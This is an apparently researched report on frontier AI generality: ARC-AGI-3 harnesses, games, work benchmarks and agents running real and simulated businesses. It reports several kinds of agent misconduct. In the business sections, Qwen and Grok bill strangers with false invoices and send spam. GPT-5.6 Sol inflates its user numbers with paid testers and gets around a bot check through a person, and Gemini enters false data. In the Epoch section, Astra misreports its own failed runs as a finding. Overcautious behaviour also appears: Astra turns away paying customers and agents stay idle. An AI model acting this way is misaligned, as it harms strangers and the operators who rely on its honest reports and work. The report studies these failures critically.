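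With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Once a frontier model had worked out a game's mechanics, it usually finished about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

The comparison favors Astra in one way and people in another. Astra could deliberate without a time limit before each move, while people had about 20 minutes and earned more by finishing more games, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. But the baseline includes only people who completed the level, which on the last levels of a hard game can mean the best two or three of a dozen players.

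Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus the $5 bonus for each game they finished.

### Which harness measures the model?

ARC Prize originally planned to keep task-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard. It argued that a future general AI would not need such help, and it had evidence that scores achieved with it could mislead. With a harness that Duke University researchers built after studying a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, and the model couldn't work out the strategies that the others needed.

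OpenAI objected instead to the benchmark's standard harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple-looking puzzles. They found that the harness kept the model's moves and brief accompanying notes but discarded the private reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 40 frames fit.

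They then turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had previously got past the first. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

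Chollet accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for this test. Models are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but he thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

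Publishing both scores did not prevent confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

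TNW's headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the same standard harness, so the harness can't explain the difference. Even with its reasoning retained in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%. The exact gap between the two models is uncertain because that experiment used the public games, which ARC Prize first called easier than the semi-private ones and now calls harder. But the choice of games alone can't explain a gap this large, so both the model and its memory had to improve.

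Astra also scored higher on the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas a model that reasons briefly in private loses those thoughts after each move. If so, scores on the standard harness partly depend on whether a model writes its reasoning where the harness keeps it.

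The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. The human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The adapter gives a model roughly that ability and no tools. Under the standard harness, a model is more like a person who forgets everything between moves except what they have written down. Working that way is a useful skill for an agent, and the scores of 70% to 81% show that the best models have a good deal of it, but the human players didn't need it.

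Results from purpose-built harnesses deserve more suspicion, because a harness can contain its designers' insight. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directed models to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen and use it to plan. With this harness, a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the totals somewhat. Even so, the July models evidently had most of the necessary skills but did not organise them unprompted, whereas two months later Astra was building similar programs on its own.

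### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not regard beating its test as proof of general intelligence. It says the games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. It is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

Determinism makes learning much easier. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one careful observation can answer a question, and the player can record everything they need in a few lines of notation. In the tower-building task, by contrast, each measurement had a random error, so an agent had to judge how many readings to take. Closed-ended goals also help. Every level has a solution, and the game confirms it as soon as the player finds it, whereas someone running a shop gets no such confirmation.

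The test also covers only part of what goal-completeness requires. An agent that does well has worked out many different win conditions in unfamiliar environments without retraining, which no chess engine can do. But the designers chose all those conditions and never had the agent pursue a different outcome, such as losing in the fewest moves. The games may also have been less new to the models than to the human players, since developers may have trained the models on similar puzzles.

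### Pokémon and other commercial games

Commercial games test almost the opposite combination of skills. In *Pokémon FireRed*, the player explores a large region, trains creatures to fight, defeats eight gym leaders and then fights a final series of champions, which typically takes a person dozens of hours. The goal is well known, and a language model has probably read many guides to the game. The hard part is to keep pursuing the goal through thousands of small decisions without getting lost or forgetting what it has already done.

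GPT-5.6 Sol completed *Pokémon FireRed* on the livestream GPT_Plays_Pokemon. Its harness gave it only images of the screen, so it had to recognise walls, doors and menus by sight instead of reading them as data. OpenAI also reports that the model beat *Slay the Spire*, a card game about climbing a tower of randomly arranged fights, by operating a computer through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The cards and enemies change from run to run, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have been enough.

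Its sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, was a better test of novelty because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model could not have learned from guides to the new game, although it could still draw on what it knew about the first. These demonstrations are single successes, so they don't show how often the model would fail.

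GPT-5.6 Sol has also played *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change what counts as winning. The rules appear on the board as blocks of words, such as "flag is win", which the player can push around. In the runs that OpenAI cites, the model has completed only the early stages so far.

The model that finished *FireRed* scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. On the public games, it stayed below OpenAI's estimate for the average person even with its memory restored. It could manage a long game with a familiar goal before it could manage short games with unknown goals. Success in a famous game, however long, is therefore poor evidence that an agent could handle an unfamiliar one.

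## How evenly do they perform across kinds of intellectual work?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 confirms a win as soon as the player reaches it. In most paid work, a client or manager asks for something, such as a forecast or a piece of software, and then judges whether the result is good enough, often by unwritten standards. Current models are very uneven at such goals. They solve nearly every problem on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but when a small research group tested them on its own everyday work, no model fully met the group's standards on any task.

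### Mathematics and forecasting

Current AI systems are strongest in mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest section of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had also already helped solve long-open mathematical problems, which had no answer key.

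GPT-6 Astra is less exceptional at programming than at mathematics. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra got a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 got 167 in software engineering, even though it was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on the overall index.

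Forecasting became a strength more recently. Metaculus, a website where people predict events and earn points for accuracy, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is 0.26 points, which is tiny compared with the variation between questions and no real evidence that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). The best individual professionals are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

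de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change on another test, ForecastBench, where AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters by July. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued only a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

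### Research and software at AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the tasks the company's researchers give to coding agents. The table shows the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
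|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

These are real users' tasks, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks, but researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers stop delegating work that agents do badly, and it falls if they delegate more ambitious work. OpenAI warns that such changes may have affected the comparison between March and October.

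An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. That makes sense if failures are easy to notice and the researcher can do the task another way. Usefulness to an expert is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent would reach the same goals alone.

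Models also get middling scores on software benchmarks with demanding graders. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks from open-source projects and tests whether a project's maintainers could accept the change, including its design, rather than just whether the code runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that in its experience models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term effects of a change.

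The previous version of this test had smaller tasks and less strict standards. Five leading models from five developers scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on that version, and between 24.3% and 45.5% on the new one. Models that score almost equally on moderately hard work can therefore get very different scores on harder work in the same field.

Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on many practical jobs and judged it much more favourably, placing it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Both judgements may be right, but for different goals, since someone who needs a working program by tonight may be happy with code that a maintainer would send back.

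### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, staff listed the criteria they would expect a human colleague to meet, so a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

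The models may have scored 65% by meeting the easier criteria, so the score does not mean that they did two thirds of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, even though it had received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

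The average leaves out at least one success. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes the models look worse than they are across the whole job.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

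With so few tasks, one or two bad results could account for much of that gap. But such a gap is to be expected with an index built on benchmarks, because two models can reach the same average with different strengths. The index also gives little weight to abilities that few benchmarks test, such as choosing which of ten findings to lead with.

### Tests that span many occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, was designed to sample paid work more broadly. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the United States economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the necessary files. Other professionals then compared each model's deliverable with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under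 half of the cases.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch passed 2.5% of projects, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% incomplete or malformed deliverables.

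Both launch results describe models that are now more than a year old, but the contrast between them is still useful because the two tests came out within weeks of each other and both were presented as representing economically valuable work. GDPval consists mostly of producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects involve design, animation or audio. An average across "intellectual work" therefore depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

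The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis makes that choice explicitly in its newer benchmark, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track the value of frontier models, but it makes GDPx a weaker guide to generality because it leaves out fields where an expensive model has less to offer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering. That same month, Fable 5.2 did much better than Astra on Epoch AI's tasks.

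### Does length explain the differences?

Perhaps models do badly at some kinds of work only because the tasks take longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied length more closely than anyone else. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. It does not mean how long the agent runs, which is usually much less. The method fits a curve to the results:

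chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* describes how strongly task length affects success. *β* is typically about 0.6 for METR's software tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

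OpenAI's October figures follow nearly the same pattern. Success fell from 46% in the shorter band to 35% in the longer one, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6. The kind of work made a much bigger difference. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code, so the odds of failure were about eleven times as high for serving code. If length alone explained that gap, and each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by the same 1.6, the serving tasks would have to take a person almost forty times as long as the monitoring tasks. The two kinds of task probably differ in length, but a difference that large is unlikely.

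Even in a single field, an AI system can reliably complete some tasks and fail at others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% rate therefore came mostly from averaging tasks it always completed with tasks it never did.

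METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. These figures are now out of date, and many were rough estimates because several benchmarks had no data on how long people took to do the tasks.

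METR also found kinds of work where a task's length hardly affects how well models do. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price clients paid didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed. The time and money people spend on a task may not reflect how hard it is for a model.

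In computer use, those difficulties can be mundane. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary software, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent could plan a task perfectly and still fail because it kept missing the button. Computer use was far behind in 2025, but by September 2026 it was no longer an obvious weak spot. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations by OpenAI.

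Task length has also become harder to use as a measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR's tasks also still come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pointed out in 2025 that the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the benchmarks it compared.

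### Checking, context and judgement

The success rates in the next table measure different things, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean better work. The last column is more informative than the percentages.

| Work | Best result | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | A program checks the answer |
| Forecasting | 0.26 points per question behind professionals (ten best bots) | The event happens or it doesn't |
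| AI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% (OpenAI's internal agents) | The agent finishes without human help |
| Changes to open-source software | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | The change meets maintainers' standards |
| Tasks from Epoch AI's own work | 82% of criteria, no task fully passed (Claude Fable 5.2) | Staff grade it as they would a colleague's work |

Models do best where success has an undisputed definition. In a study of whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which the leading companies had deliberately targeted. Programs can check answers in both subjects automatically, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning on a huge scale. (How far that training helps with other kinds of work is a separate matter.)

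Forecasting suggests that AI systems can do well even when their answers can't be checked quickly. Bots have almost caught up with professional forecasters, though a live question may take months to resolve. Developers can avoid that wait by testing a model on questions that resolved after its training data ended. The outcome is a fact that no grader has to judge, so each forecast can be checked reliably, as answers in mathematics can.

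The grading method can make a large difference to measured performance. METR reports that agents' success on software tasks drops substantially when it judges the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Automatic tests cover only the parts of the goal that somebody wrote into them, so a change can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard to maintain.

OpenAI's figures don't fit this explanation so neatly. Agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at working on serving code, even though one can measure serving code's output and speed, while deciding if a strange dip in a training run is a real problem takes some judgement. Serving code may be hard because it has to work with a large existing system, and a mistake in one part can show up only when everything runs together.

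That points to context, meaning what people know about a project from working on it. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or contractor could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time. A model with a long time horizon may therefore match a good contractor but still be far behind an experienced employee.

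Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from real companies, with jobs such as fixing billing, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The top-ranked agent, which used Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Unfamiliar company rules probably contributed to the failures, but the test has only ten tasks and no matching public set. The open-source tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, whose code anyone can read, weren't much easier for the best models, so private knowledge can't fully explain the failures.

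Epoch AI's graphic is better evidence because the model did receive the context. It had many examples of the style it was supposed to follow but failed to pick out what made them good. Hong found a related weakness in November. Models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

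Poor judgement of this kind limits what a model can achieve with extra time. If it writes ten proofs, it can keep one that a proof checker accepts, but if it designs ten charts, it has to choose between them itself and may pick a cluttered one. More context and a longer run would improve the chart only if the model could also recognise an improvement.

Forecasting also requires judgement, so models have it in some areas. Their judgement seems weakest when the only standard is particular people's preferences, such as an editor's sense of which result matters. Those preferences are part of the goal when a person says "make this chart good enough to publish", and a human colleague learns them over months of corrections. They matter even more when an agent must set its own intermediate goals, as in running a business.

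## What happens when they are given an open-ended goal such as making money?

An agent given an open-ended goal, such as making money, has to decide how to achieve it, whereas an assigned task specifies what to produce, such as a proof, a chart or a change to some code. To make money, the agent must pick a business and then subgoals, such as building a website or finding a supplier. It can complete every subgoal without getting any closer to a profit.

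Feedback is also slower and harder to interpret. A proof checker quickly shows whether a proof is valid, but a shop that sells nothing on its first day may have a bad product, a bad advert or no visitors yet. The agent must also deal with customers who ignore it, suppliers who bargain and websites that block it as a bot. People who ask an agent to make money don't list every unacceptable way to do it, and they rarely specify, for example, that it shouldn't bill strangers for work they never ordered.

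### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses, published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) on 5 December 2026. In this test, three models came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

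All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Its adverts cost an average of $65 for each business. It would not agree to the terms of service of websites that its businesses needed, and it read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, adds that Andon Labs attributed Astra's conclusion to pessimism more than data.

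The pessimism happened to be correct, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have ended up with more money than any of the fifteen businesses. But profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of business skill, because a new business pays for its website and adverts before it earns anything. After three days, a promising shop and a hopeless one might both be $200 down.

More time alone might not have made Fable profitable. It took in $698 and lost $1,013, so it must have spent about $1,711. That is an average of $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Some of the spending was presumably one-off, but at anything like that rate, more sales would have increased the loss. Fable would have had to find better adverts, raise its prices or drop its worst ideas. Half of its losses came from one business, which printed funeral programmes at a day's notice. With only five businesses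 per model, a single bad idea can change the ranking.

Nobody has published results for people given the same money and 77 hours. The nearest comparison is the share of advert clicks that led to a purchase, which Faisal gives as 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought Fable about 26 sales and $1,640, so it would almost have broken even before any extra cost of filling those orders. The 4% figure is an unfair standard for a new shop, because established shops have reviews and returning customers. However, the losses are understated because they exclude the cost of running the models.

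### Invoices, spam and sleep

Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents with real money, set fewer rules. In July 2026, its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* described a 24-hour run in which the model had $350, its own computer and a working iPhone app with 61 users. The lab told the model to grow the business as much as possible.

GPT-5.6 Sol began sensibly by taking stock of the cash, users and subscriptions and finding parts of the app it could improve. It decided that attracting users mattered more than better code, but it couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta. It also lost three hours when its computer froze, because it hadn't noticed that Chrome was using up all the memory. It did succeed with one honest approach, which was to ask the founder of a patient support group for permission to mention the app there.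 When a bot check blocked the post, it persuaded him to post for it.

As the deadline approached, the model paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. It sent many emails to people who had tried an early version. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The business ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

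The second experiment, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026), gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and running the models cost about $2,800 more.

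Qwen 3.8 opened a service that audited public software projects for a fee. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, to send strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. It had also collected addresses from a job-search forum, and one recipient complained of about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

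Other agents did very little. Each could pause itself for any length of time, and almost all of them spent most of the 72 hours paused. One model, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours in a row. These businesses had no customers, so the agents had no customer's decision to wait for. A person in that position with money left would usually try a second idea.

### Does this count as pursuing the goal?

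Qwen was pursuing the literal goal, since sending an invoice makes a payment more likely. But it was not pursuing what the person who wrote the goal wanted, because people who ask for money generally mean money they will be allowed to keep. That person's intent is the better standard for judging generality. Max H counted interpreting ambiguous instructions as part of how well a person in a room steers, and an employer would not credit a salesperson who met a target through false invoices. Beyond the 72 hours, the invoices were a bad way to make money even by the literal standard, because refunds and closed accounts would have followed.

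Qwen's reasoning considers whether an uninvited invoice is too aggressive, then concludes that it is "a legitimate sales action". This looks more like a failure of disposition than of understanding.

Qwen's invoices would have brought in real money if anyone had paid them, but GPT-5.6 Sol's paid testers could only make the business look bigger. GPT-5.6 Sol had pursued a number that usually rises with earnings instead of the earnings themselves, much like the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall where the coin used to be.

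MMM-Bench put more of the limits in writing, which helped only partly. Astra lost customers by interpreting one rule too strictly. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to give a false date. An agent with an open-ended goal has to work out the unstated rules and understand the purpose of the written ones. None of the three models did both while also making a profit.

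### A café and a vending machine

A longer test allows for start-up costs. In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. People make the coffee, and Mona manages the rest. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself.

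Mona handled the cafe's opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It was worse at routine ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

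Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona repeated orders because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the earlier orders had dropped out of it. That may explain the gloves, but not the eggs, because avoiding that mistake required knowledge of the kitchen and some common sense about ovens.

The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup, so the early loss was weaker evidence of the café's performance than later results. Andon Labs moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Some early customers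 had come because an AI was in charge, and that kind of interest fades. No café under human management served as a comparison, so a human manager might also have failed in the same location.

Andon Labs has had more success with an office vending machine, though not at first. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Less than a year later, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office was running so well that he doubted humans could do much better. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's product, but the claim is plausible because the agent doesn't have to invent a business, and the building gives it a steady supply of customers.

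### Simulated businesses

Simulations can test agents over long periods without risk to anyone. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. As of September, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. The best models worked steadily all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers. IntuitionLabs gives a human baseline of $844 for the original Vending-Bench, but the rules have changed since then, so the newer scores aren't directly comparable.

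*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder simulation in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. The agent writes code to query the company's databases and to set prices, advertising, research spending and customer support. It never sees how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Spending reduces cash immediately, while the benefits of research or a better reputation may take weeks to appear. Competitors also keep improving, which raises what customers expect.

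In the best of their three runs, only three of sixteen models finished above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each also went bankrupt at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, around day 190. Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the run and aimed 88% of its development spending at particular groups of customers. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranks third on Vending-Bench 2, cut spending early and waited, and it ended with about $71,000.

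A simple program with no language model beat all the agents, with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The contest wasn't quite equal, because Chen and colleagues tried various settings of the program in the simulator and kept the best, while the agents had to learn the market as they went. But the result shows that a steady, unremarkable strategy was enough to beat the agents, whose clever forecasting code did not make up for their inconsistency.

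GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both simulations and both of Bottleneck Labs' experiments, which allows a comparison with the model held constant.

| Test | Business | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated vending machine, one year | $500 became $9,619 on average |
| CEO-Bench | Simulated software company, 500 days | $1 million became $11.3 million once; two bankruptcies |
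| Bottleneck Labs, first experiment | Real iPhone app, 24 hours | No new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, second experiment | Real business of its own choice, 72 hours | No revenue |

Time explains some of the difference, since few new businesses earn much in three days. The harnesses also differed, which can matter a great deal. On CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's own Codex than in the researchers' minimal harness. But the simulations also remove the problem that the agents failed to overcome in the real world. Their designers ensure that customers exist, that advertising reaches them and that every tool works. In Bottleneck Labs' second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to fix businesses' web pages and got no reply. Success in a simulated business is therefore good evidence that a model can manage a business over a long period, but weak evidence that it can start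 one.

### Goals other than profit

AI Digest's AI Village has several agents work side by side on open-ended goals, many unrelated to money. One goal was to beat the hardest game they could. Claude Opus 4.6 recorded twelve wins at ten games in four days, including a perfect score in the text game Colossal Cave Adventure. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 4, a weakened setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded more than 13 wins at arithmetic and Hangman.

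These agents were far more productive than the ones running businesses, because they could start at once and see their scores within minutes. But the goal was to beat one very hard game, and winning at Hangman several times did not achieve that. When left to choose their own subgoals, some of the agents drifted towards games they could win, where they could count their wins.

Another goal in the Village was to perform acts of kindness, which has no score. Willison recalls that the agents sent unsolicited messages of appreciation, and that one recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, did not want his. An agent can easily send an email and record the task as done, but whether the email was kind depends on the recipient. Willison similarly objects to the café because such experiments take up the time of people outside them.

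## Can they pursue goals through a simulated or physical body?

Mona, the agent that manages the café in Stockholm, orders the bread, but people make the coffee. Making coffee requires a body, and acting through a body adds four difficulties.

- **Control is continuous.** A chess player picks one move from a short list, while a robot arm needs new settings for every joint many times a second.
- **Perception is incomplete.** A camera shows one side of a jug and nothing about how full it is.
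- **The world keeps moving.** The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 stand still while a model thinks, but a falling cup doesn't.
- **The right kind of data is scarce.** The internet has countless videos of people cooking, but almost none record the movements of each joint. Even for video games, the researchers behind *NitroGen* (2026) had to work out players' inputs from public videos with software. They collected 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games this way.

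A character in a 3D video game poses most of these problems without the risk of breaking anything, so researchers often start there.

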